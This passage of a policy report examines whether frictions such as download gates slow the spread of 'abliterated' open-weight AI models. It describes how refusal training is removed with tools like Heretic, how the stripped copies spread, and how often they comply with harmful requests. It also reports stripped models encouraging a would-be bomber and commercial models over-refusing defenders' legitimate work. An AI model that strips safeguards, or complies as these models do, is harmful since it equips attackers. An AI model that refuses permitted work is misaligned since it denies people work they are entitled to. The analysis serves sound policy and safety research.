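# Do small frictions slow the spread of safety-stripped AI models?

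## How safety-stripped models are made, shared and run

A safety-stripped model is an AI model from which somebody has deliberately removed the trained refusals, so that it answers requests the original would decline. It is made from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. The people who make stripped versions usually call them "uncensored" or "abliterated", and public websites host thousands of them. Skilled people were making such models before easy tools existed. Software now automates the removal, shrinks the result to fit a home computer and starts it with one command. Some developers and websites, however, require users to log in or complete a licence form before downloading a model. Easier tools ought to speed the spread of stripped models and these requirements ought to slow it, but it is hard to say by how much.

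### Weights and refusals

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The company behind a closed model such as ChatGPT keeps the weights on its own computers and gives the public access through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight developer publishes them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes open-weight release from open source in the older sense, because many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. Without these, an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

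Developers teach models to refuse through extra training. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes the two usual methods. In the first, human ratings of answers train a second model, which is then used to train the original model to give the answers people prefer. In the second, the developer adjusts the original model's weights directly, using examples of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods build refusal into the weights. Companies often also add filters outside the model to screen its inputs and outputs.

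Anyone who has the model file can undo both layers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that switching off an outside filter is trivial. Removing the refusals takes more work, but they are a pattern in the model's numbers, which the holder can change. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make tampering onerous. This is friction in the strict sense, a small burden in time, effort, skill or exposure that does not make an act impossible. So far it has not stopped competent testers. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tried 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at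 scale'* (2026).

A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI returned users to the earlier version. It cannot do this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies on their own machines.

### From download to use

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces how one model, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, was made, shared and run. The AI service Venice.ai commissioned it from the creator of Dolphin, a long-running family of uncensored models.

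**1. Download of the original.** The creator started from Mistral-Small-24B, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral. A developer can add friction here with a gate, which is a step users must complete before downloading, such as logging in, sharing contact details or waiting for approval. The lightest gate is a licence click-through, where users only have to agree to terms of use. These terms are hard to enforce after the download. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence forbade.

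A developer can also hold the weights back for a while. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists staged release and identity checks among the available tools, and adds that halting downloads can slow a model's spread even though it recalls nothing. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed the weights of its GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier Chinese case. OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss in the same way a year before, and hundreds of abliterated versions appeared once it was out, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

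Re-uploading a model can remove friction at this step. Sokhansanj observes that third parties who host a copy do not necessarily require the login that the original host did.

**2. Removing the refusals.** The two main methods are fine-tuning and abliteration. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small dataset, here one chosen to reward compliance. A form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power produces a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that changes the model's output. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without retraining, to suppress the internal signal that refusal depends on. Some makers then merge the stripped model with another to improve its abilities. A model made from another in any of these ways is called a derivative. The Venice edition combined fine-tuning with direct editing, and Venice reports a refusal rate of 2.2%.

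Stripping a model's protections never took much money. Sokhansanj cites a team that used 2024 technology to remove most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Skill was harder to find, but automatic removal software, of which Heretic is the best-known example, has reduced the need for it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the job once needed a senior data scientist and now needs a $400 laptop.

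Developers can make safety training harder to remove. The UK AI Security Institute, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering harmful material out of the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added after training. The largest models may also be harder to strip without damaging their general abilities. Sokhansanj reads the earlier studies as showing little loss of general ability, but *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports that abliteration of frontier models is uncertain and can measurably degrade them.

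**3. Upload to a model hub.** A hub is a website that hosts models for download, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. It stores them for free and lets anyone search for them. The hub can add friction by refusing a model, removing it or gating it. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found it hard to tell where the company draws the line. In early October 2026 the company took down a stripped GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber work. A month later, another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same creator was still available to users who accepted a page of conditions.

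**4. Repackaging for home computers.** Repackaging means converting a model, usually by compressing it, into a file that runs on ordinary machines. Compressing a model with 24 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks it from about 48 gigabytes to about 12, small enough for a good laptop, though the model loses some accuracy. People other than the model's maker do most of this work. They produced 73 repackaged versions of the Venice edition, and one of the busiest repackagers runs a public request system with some 3,000 discussions.

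According to 10a Labs, most application developers can't practically use a model until someone repackages it. It also calls repackaging the narrowest point in the chain, because three accounts made about half of all the compressed copies it found. A hub that wanted to add friction could therefore focus on a few accounts, at least until others started repackaging models.

**5. Use.** The user still needs hardware and has to set up the model. One-command installers such as Ollama remove most of the set-up, and ready-made applications and Telegram bots remove the rest. 10a Labs counted 77 public code projects that call either Venice's service or the Venice edition itself, including coding assistants, chatbots and at least one clone of the criminal chatbot WormGPT.

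Hosted services also remove the need for hardware. Hadley notes that no home machine can run a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, but calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once a company runs the model for paying customers. Such companies now exist. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. At the end of August 2026 a Palo Alto startup named Abliteration launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, as Wright (2026) reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Unlike a downloaded copy, a hosted model has an operator who can check identities, keep records and close accounts. For that reason, Hadley wants legal obligations to apply to these operators.

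### The case for these models, and the worries

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls the trained refusals censorship. He told NPR that a model is a means of retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. His larger objection is that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable to ask. He expects existing power structures to become permanent if only the powerful have unrestricted models. He is already working to keep Heretic available in case the platforms remove abliterated models.

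The practical case for stripped models comes mostly from security work. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent and gave the attack records to leading commercial models, which blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). GLM-5.2 was an ordinary release that had not been stripped, so the incident is better evidence that over-cautious refusals do harm than that abliteration is useful. Stripped models meet the same demand, though, and the seller Abliteration appears to be courting developers annoyed by such refusals. Other uses are less visible. Schwartz mentions catching offenders, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland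 Security, says police may use a modified model to simulate attacks. Abliteration sets some limits of its own and says its models will not write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

After NCITE showed abliterated models to members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles said that people could use them to destroy lives and build weapons of mass destruction. Hunter worries more about the models' tone than the information they give. He has watched them cheerfully encourage a would-be bomber, and he fears the effect on someone isolated. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies sell access to such models without any regulation. As of early September 2026, Wright found no federal policy that required developers to build in particular safeguards, and a voluntary scheme for pre-release checks exempted open-source models.

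Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests. Across the whole sample, 57% of responses were full refusals, while the two safety-stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

A ready-made stripped copy adds less to what attackers can do if the original's safeguards are easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could use simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Stokel-Walker reports that in separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. Fasano and colleagues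 work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. They acknowledge that the same abilities also help defenders.

Few of the critics want to end open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open weights with decentralising power and enabling safety research, and Hadley thinks the future of AI probably depends on them. The narrower dispute is over how easy it should be to get a stripped model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering stripped models to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

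### Five meanings of spread, and two effects

Woodward's gap is a claim about spread, and people use that word for at least five different things.

| Meaning | What researchers can count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models made | Entries on a hub | Private models; many entries may be copies of one model |
| Downloads | The hub's own counter | How many people are behind it; copies passed on elsewhere |
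| Applications built | Public code projects that call a stripped model | Whether anyone runs them |
| People using them | Survey answers, accounts with hosted services | Use on a private machine, which the developer cannot see |
| Harmful acts | Court cases, incident records, posts on criminal forums | Undetected acts; whether the model made a difference |

These can change independently. A tool might multiply the models on a hub without adding users, if the same few enthusiasts publish more. There is also less evidence towards the bottom of the table, where the stakes are highest. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications it found as explicitly malicious, but that describes their intended purpose, and nobody knows how often they were used. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models,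 which is closer to evidence of harm. Hadley's group has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, though that count covers AI tools in general.

For each meaning there are two effects to compare. The push is the additional spread caused by convenience tooling, meaning software or services that make it easier to make, find or run a model. The drag is the spread that gates prevent. Neither can be observed directly, because each depends on what would have happened without the tool or gate. Downloads made with an easy tool add to the push only if they would not have happened without it. A gate prevents little if most of the people it turns away get the same model elsewhere, which economists call substitution. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, which are changes that researchers did not make but that let them compare outcomes with and without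 a tool or gate.

Some frictions affect only the person who makes a stripped model, and others affect everyone who runs it. If Mistral had gated its original model, the creator of the Venice edition would have had to pass the gate once, and everyone who later used the shared copy would have avoided it. By contrast, each person who runs the model at home needs a capable computer. Heretic reduces friction mainly for makers, while installers and hosted services reduce it for everyone else.

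## Theory: when a small cost changes behaviour and when it does not

One inequality describes most of the frictions between an original model and the people who run a stripped copy of it. A person acts if the benefit of acting, b, exceeds the cost, c. Adding a friction f raises the threshold to c + f, which deters only people whose benefit lies between c and c + f. The size of the effect depends on how many people are in that range. The same friction can deter nearly everyone in a large group with mild interest and no one in a small group of enthusiasts.

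Suppose 1,000 people want to use a stripped model. Nine hundred are casual users who would tolerate 10 minutes of extra effort, and 100 are determined users who would tolerate 10 hours. If someone adds a 15-minute step, the casual users drop out, the determined users carry on, and the number of users falls by 90%. The effect rises in jumps, when the total effort passes the limit a group will tolerate. An 8-minute step would stop nobody, two 8-minute steps would stop 900 people, and a 9-hour step would stop no more people than the 15-minute one.

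The time a setup tool saves is a poor guide to how much it spreads stripped models. Suppose it takes two hours to get a stripped model running. Determined users will do this, but another 900 people will only do it if it takes five minutes. A program that cuts the time to 15 minutes saves each determined user an hour and 45 minutes but adds no users, while cutting another 10 minutes adds all 900.

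The barrier reduces the number of users by 90%, but how much it reduces harm depends on how much of the harm comes from determined users. If the average determined user does k times as much harm as the average casual user, the barrier prevents 900/(900 + 100k) of the total harm.

| Harm per determined user, compared with a casual user | Share of harm the barrier prevents |
|---|---|
| The same | 90% |
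| 9 times as much | 50% |
| 100 times as much | 8% |
| 1,000 times as much | Under 1% |

A barrier that stops only casual users can still prevent most of the harm, even if determined users are more dangerous on average. Suppose a model has 900 casual users and 100 determined ones, and 5% of the casual users and 20% of the determined ones would do something bad with it. The barrier would then stop 45 of the 65 wrongdoers. This would be a large gain against harassment with faked images, which many people commit on a small scale. It would help little against an attack that one competent person could carry out alone, because 20 determined wrongdoers would remain. Critics of gates who object that friction stops only the harmless usually have the bottom rows in mind, and they are right about some harms of this second kind.

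The effect of a small cost also depends on how easily people can avoid it. If a gate takes 15 minutes but an ungated copy takes two minutes to find, the gate in effect adds two minutes, and in this example it stops nobody. Studies of drug and piracy markets have measured this kind of substitution. For AI models, a gate's effect depends a good deal on how likely it is that an ungated copy exists.

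### Frictions met once and frictions met by everyone

A gate on an original model is a one-time friction, since one person can pass it and share a copy with everybody else. Suppose N people could each pass the gate, and each independently re-shares the model with probability p. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For N = 1,000 and p = 0.001, the chance of a leak is about 63%. At p = 0.01, it is over 99.99%. To keep it below 5%, a developer would need p to be under about 1 in 20,000.

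If a gate turns away 90% of the 1,000 people, N falls to 100. At p = 0.01, the chance of a re-shared copy is still 63%. The people who stay are the keen ones and are probably more likely to make and publish derivatives, which would push that chance higher. Once the copy is up, the 900 who were turned away can download it too. A gate can therefore cut downloads of the original by 90% and leave the number of eventual users almost unchanged.

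The formula is crude because it treats people's decisions as independent and considers only whether a copy ever appears. If something such as a credible legal threat influences everyone at once, a leak is less likely than the formula gives for the same average p. The formula also counts a copy as a failure even if it takes three months to appear or a hub soon deletes it. One-time friction can prevent a leak if N is very small, though a model with so few recipients is hardly open-weight. With ten vetted recipients and p = 0.001, the chance of a leak is 1%.

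Automatic removal software raises p. Suppose 1 in 10,000 downloaders would once have stripped a model and published the result, and an easy tool raises this to 1 in 100. For a model with 1,000 downloaders, the chance of a public stripped version rises from just under 10% to near certainty. A model with a million downloaders was almost certain to have a public stripped version even without the tool, though the tool may make the first copy appear sooner and lead to more copies. If these numbers are roughly right, Heretic and similar tools matter most for less popular models.

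Per-user friction, which every user must meet, does not unravel in this way. Examples include the need for a capable home computer and an identity check at a hosted service where customers can't easily share accounts. The threshold example applies in full to such steps. But they can still fail if somebody writes software that removes them for everyone, as one-command installers did with set-up.

### Trivial inconveniences

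The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009) that real people are often like the casual users who give up after 10 minutes, even when a lot is at stake. His main example is internet censorship in China, which he got around in an internet café with a free online proxy. He thinks anyone who can follow instructions could do the same, but that the government can tolerate this because a little trouble is enough to stop casual browsing. In his view, the people who take the trouble mostly distrust the government already and have a fair idea of what the foreign sites will tell them.

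He also mentions shoppers who buy an $800 television because of its $200 rebate and then never send in the form. He recalls that when the blog Overcoming Bias offered to publish contributions emailed to a moderator, few people sent any, while many wrote for the forum Less Wrong.

These are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. Alexander admits that he held back from emailing the blog partly because putting himself forward felt awkward. The rebate does not fit the simple threshold model, because few people value half an hour at $200. Either the form feels like much more of a burden than the minutes it takes, or people never weigh the effort against the money. Alexander knows of no unifying theory and suggests loss aversion or a lack of willpower. If he is right, minutes are a bad measure of f, and a small friction can stop people who have a good deal to gain. Suicide prevention provides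 much better evidence of this than rebates do. Alexander does concede the other half of the objection, that people who are specifically looking for the forbidden sites get through.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), builds on Alexander with a scale that runs from 0, where a thing happens by default, to 6, where it is physically impossible. The most important boundary for stripped models is between level 1 (legal, advertised and nearly effortless) and level 2 (available, but annoying to get). Mowshowitz's example is American sports betting, which moved from level 2 to level 1. Advertisements filled billboards and game broadcasts, and participation rose sharply. He would move it back to level 2, where people could still bet at physical venues or, if they cared enough, evade the rules. But the law, the advertising and the phone apps changed together, so we can't tell from this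 episode how much of the rise came from lower effort alone.

Mowshowitz thinks relative friction matters more than absolute friction. On this view, many people switch to a harmless alternative when a harmful option becomes slightly less convenient, and switch back when the harmless one does. Stripped models compete with ordinary ones, so a developer whose model refuses innocent requests makes stripped models relatively more convenient. Mowshowitz also expects people to adjust slowly at first and then quickly, as norms change. If so, comparing the months just before and after a new tool appears would understate its eventual effect.

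Neither writer wants friction everywhere. Mowshowitz presumes that friction is bad unless there is a particular reason for it, because lost time benefits nobody. The legal scholars Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, are more favourable to it. They think the relentless push to eliminate friction online has hidden social harms, and they want regulation to restore some, such as a delay before a social media post appears.

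### Ordeals

Economists have a more exact account of who gives up. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked when a government should deliberately make a benefit unpleasant to claim. They called a requirement an "ordeal" if it burdens the applicant and benefits no one else. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples from health care. An ordeal can be useful because the government can't see who needs the benefit most, but it can see who will endure something to get it. Suppose a payment would be worth 100 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another. An ordeal that takes away 11 units would deter the second person and leave the first with a net gain of 89.

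This is the threshold model again, used to choose the right people instead of reducing their number. An ordeal keeps the people who gain most. In a welfare programme, those are the people the government wants to help, but at a gate on stripped models they include both security researchers and criminals with a profitable use in mind. A time-consuming gate deters the curious and leaves both of these groups. It can even select the wrong people. If a researcher values the model at 50 and a fraudster values it at 60, a tedious procedure that each rates as a burden of 55 stops only the researcher. In this case, the theory supports the objection that friction stops the harmless.

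The theory also suggests that a friction would work better if it fell mainly on people who intend harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition for a useful ordeal is that it burdens impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. For example, a welfare scheme might demand menial work at low pay. People with no better option lose little by this, but impostors lose hours in which they could earn a concealed income. For a stripped model, the equivalent is having to reveal a real name and employer. The burden of that exposure might be 2 for the researcher and 70 for the fraudster.

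A licence click-through takes everyone the same few seconds, so it does not burden one group more than another. If it deters anyone in particular, it deters people who dislike breaking a promise. An identity check can be selective, provided somebody verifies the identity and the researcher who receives the file does not re-share it.

Even a well-targeted ordeal burdens some of the wrong people. Nichols and Zeckhauser mention a girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would cover her only if she stayed in hospital. They defend the rule as sound on average, because most people in great medical need would rather be in hospital, but no one would object to the exception President Reagan made for her.

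A harsher ordeal does not necessarily select better. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, by Alatas, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Indonesia in which aid reached the poor more accurately when households had to apply for it. But moving the application site further away reduced the number of applicants without improving the selection.

### The work-averse attacker

Mowshowitz remarks that full protection against a determined fraudster or thief is far too expensive, and that it is better to impose enough friction that "they don't bother". *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) reports that criminals do pass up opportunities on a large scale. Public databases listed about 50,000 vulnerabilities, or flaws in software, but attackers on the web were using only about 100 of them at scale. Security planners have traditionally assumed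 that an attacker will sooner or later use every weakness available.

Allodi and colleagues explain this by fixed costs. It is expensive to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, and very cheap to keep using one that already works. An old exploit loses its value only gradually, as owners patch their machines, so an attacker who dislikes work will wait. They derive how long it takes before a new exploit is worth its cost:

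T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M]

Here C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue per compromised machine, M is the number of additional machines the exploit would reach, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The attacker waits longer as C rises and less time as r or M rises. The traditional all-powerful attacker is the special case in which C falls to zero.

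They tested these predictions on records that the security company Symantec had collected from more than a million machines by July 2013. The data contained 2.3 million observations of one attack following another. Repeats of the same attack dominated. Attacks on a new flaw took about 800 days to become as common as attacks on the old one, and among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, had earlier put the working life of an exploit at two years.

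Attackers also used only one exploit per version of a program. The one exception, in Internet Explorer 7, fits the theory rather well, because one exploit's code was little more than a rearrangement of the other's, so the extra exploit took almost no work.

Allodi and colleagues' findings are the best answer to the claim that friction stops only harmless people, because the attackers they studied all meant harm. But the findings cover only mass attackers, not the specialised groups that pursue a few valuable targets and are the most capable of something catastrophic. The regressions also explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern could have other causes. Few people may have the skill to write exploits, although the busy underground market makes them doubt this, or the components of an attack may be hard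 to buy. These alternative explanations matter less to someone deciding on a gate than to a theorist, because scarce skill and scarce suppliers are also frictions.

The re-sharing formula needs a qualification in light of this, because it takes p as given, and p depends on whether anyone has a reason to act. Mass attackers seldom write their own exploits and mostly get them from a shared pool, for instance by renting them. Developing an exploit is therefore a one-time friction, and with so many attackers the formula implies that somebody would soon overcome it. For most flaws nobody did, because the old exploits still worked well enough.

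People who strip AI models often have a reason to do the work. It takes them little effort or money, and many do it from conviction or for reputation. Allodi and colleagues allow for an attacker whose only reward is kudos on a hacker forum. Stripped models should therefore appear quickly. Criminals may adopt them much more slowly, at least while their present methods are profitable.

The Symantec records also date from a time when C was high. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. As such costs fall, the predicted wait shortens and ordinary criminals become more like the all-powerful attacker. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit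 is only one step in a longer process. In the Firefox case, the attacker would still need a website that victims visit. Cheaper exploits do not remove the friction from these other steps.

### The value of delay

A gate that is certain to fail eventually may still delay harm. For harms that potential victims can do little to prepare for, such as harassment with faked images, a two-week delay prevents about two weeks' worth of harm. The same delay can prevent more harm from attacks on software, because defenders may find and repair flaws in the meantime, which also reduces later harm.

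Defenders already have some time, because open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026). It tested the models on 70 short cyber tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

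AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had few such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Other measurements give similar results. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap looks smaller if a single success is enough. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack in April 2026. In July, shortly before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, a preliminary assessment by AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model completed the attack in one of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 was therefore about three months behind on a first success, but it was further behind on reliability, since the best closed models succeeded in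 six or seven of 10 attempts.

A gate adds a modest delay compared with lags of this size. If an ability reaches open models five months after closed ones, a gate that holds back the stripped copy for two weeks lengthens the wait by about a tenth. If the gate delays the stripped copy of every new release by two weeks, users of stripped models will always be two weeks further behind. The delay matters less for a model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose occasional refusals AISI got past with a few repeat attempts.

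How much a two-week delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which it could take more than six months for owners to patch 90% of vulnerable machines. Suppose that a fix is available from the start and that owners patch a constant share of the remaining machines each month, reaching 90% in exactly six months. Then 22% of the machines are still vulnerable after four months and 7% after seven. Adding two weeks to a four-month wait would reduce the share still vulnerable from 22% to 18%.

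Anthropic deliberately used the lag between closed and open models when it gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders first. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before open models of similar ability arrived. The benefit depends on how many of those vulnerabilities the software's owners had patched by then.

Lambert is sceptical that the head start mattered so much. He had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because there was little public evidence of change more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures came soon afterwards, and on 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. The lack of public evidence may mean that the danger was smaller than people feared,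 or that the defenders' preparation worked. It may also have been too early to tell, since work-averse attackers would not switch within weeks.

The best closed models have improved again since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. If open models lag by four to seven months, they would be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. But AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made since April.

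## Download and repository counts, and what is known of the users

In the summer of 2025, Hugging Face hosted roughly 10,000 language models that had been stripped of their refusals or that answered harmful requests for some other reason. Estimates of their total downloads range from 43 million to 179 million. Seven popular models that nobody had stripped seem to account for more than half of the difference. Neither estimate measures how many people downloaded the models.

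### The main counts

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained any of 18 terms, such as "uncensored", "abliterat" and "roleplay". After excluding image generators and other models that don't produce text, Sokhansanj was left with 8,608 repositories (the pages and files through which a hub offers models) as of 9 September 2025. They belonged to 1,303 accounts and had 43.1 million recorded downloads, though 837 of the repositories showed no figure. They were a small part of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 38.4 million downloads by itself.

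For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues gathered 17,104 candidate models by July 2025 and sorted them with a neural network that used each model's description and the models and datasets it derived from. The classifier could therefore identify an uncensored model with an uninformative description if it came from an uncensored parent and a dataset full of harmful text. It labelled 11,598 candidates as uncensored, which averaged 15,461 downloads each.

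NPR reported on 31 May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The counterterrorism centre NCITE found that abliterated models now outnumber models stripped by other methods. Also in May 2026, Heretic's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These two figures appear in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which gives no method for them.

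| Source | Date | What it counts | Models | Downloads | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Text models that match keywords | 8,608 | 43.1 million | About 5,500 |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | July 2025 | Text models that a classifier labelled uncensored | 11,598 | About 179 million | 15,461 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | Not given | Not given |
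| Weidmann, in The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with Heretic | Over 3,500 | 13 million | About 3,700 |

The first average excludes repositories with no download figure. The total of 179 million is the second study's average multiplied by its number of models.

### Why the totals differ

The ten most popular models in Lin, Li and colleagues' study account for 85 million of the 179 million downloads. Seven of the ten are original releases that nobody stripped: three Mistral models, three sizes of the older GPT-Neo, and GPT-J. They answer harmful requests because their developers did little or nothing to train them to refuse. Lin, Li and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper safeguards, whatever the reason. That definition suits a study of crime, since a criminal does not care whether somebody removed the refusals or the developer never added them, but it is the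 wrong one for measuring what removal tools have done.

The seven originals together had 72.6 million downloads. Without them, the total falls to about 107 million and the average to about 9,200 per model. Even that average is far above the typical model's count, because only 7.9% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

The two studies' methods are also similar in that both could miss a stripped model with an innocent name and no revealing tag. Lin, Li and colleagues describe their 11,598 models as discoveries among more than 700,000 on the hub, but their classifier examined only 17,104 candidates. They found 15,732 of these by searching for words such as "uncensored", "NSFW" and "lewd".

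The classifier did sort the candidates more accurately than keyword matching. On models whose status the researchers already knew, it was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. However, the researchers had mostly established that status from the models' own tags and descriptions, so the test was easier for the classifier than one using badly documented models would be. Keyword matching also includes some models that don't belong, because Sokhansanj's list contains "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed", and a role-playing model can have all its refusals intact.

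Copies inflate the model count much more than misclassification does. Of the 11,598 models, 8,647 (about 75%) were compressed versions of other uncensored models. The rest included 1,620 models trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data, 744 merged models and only 548 directly abliterated models. NPR's 6,000 abliterated models probably include many copies too. If three-quarters are copies, about 1,500 are separate abliterations. It is unclear whether Weidmann's 3,500 includes copies that other people made.

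Heretic models had existed for only months when Weidmann gave his figures, while some of the models in the other studies had been collecting downloads for years. Lower average downloads per model therefore do not show that Heretic's models are less popular.

### A few accounts with most of the downloads

Sokhansanj found that five accounts had 60.6% of the recorded downloads and that 20 accounts had 85.8%. The largest, mradermacher, had 1,593 repositories and 9.2 million downloads. A count that missed two or three of these accounts could therefore greatly understate downloads, even if its number of models was nearly right. Most of the big accounts appear to belong to individuals or small groups, some of whom are hard to identify. Sokhansanj suggests that users tend to choose providers with established reputations.

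It is less clear which files people want. Compressed models made up nearly half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's data but only 10.1% of downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that most of the compressed copies are infrastructure and see little use. If so, home users matter less than the number of copies suggests. But the download figures are hard to reconcile. All seven of mradermacher's models in the study's test sample were in GGUF, the usual compressed format for home computers, yet Sokhansanj attributes only 2.76 million downloads to GGUF files in total, less than a third of the downloads for mradermacher's account alone. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 10.1% is weak evidence about home use.

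### Whether the models behave as their labels promise

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It rose most on direct requests for harmful instructions, from almost zero to over 75%, and least on requests for biased content. The test's broad definition of "unsafe" included requests that only Chinese rules would forbid, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence.

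Lin, Li and colleagues got a somewhat lower result with 55 harmful prompts. The uncensored models they sampled answered 69% of them without refusing, compared with 23% for ordinary models. Twelve abliterated models answered 68%, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. Compressed copies behaved much like the models they were made from, so it is reasonable to treat them as stripped models, though not as new ones.

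The security company Alice reported much higher compliance. It used Heretic to strip six models and then gave them 110 dangerous prompts, according to its co-founder in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The stripped models complied with 96% to 100% of the prompts, including Nemotron, which had refused all of them before it was stripped.

These results are compatible because Alice tested models it had just stripped with a current tool, while the academic researchers tested models already on the hub, including older and less thoroughly stripped ones. A model labelled "uncensored" may still refuse a fifth to a third of harmful requests. None of the three tests checked whether the answers were accurate enough to use.

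### What a cleaned count looks like

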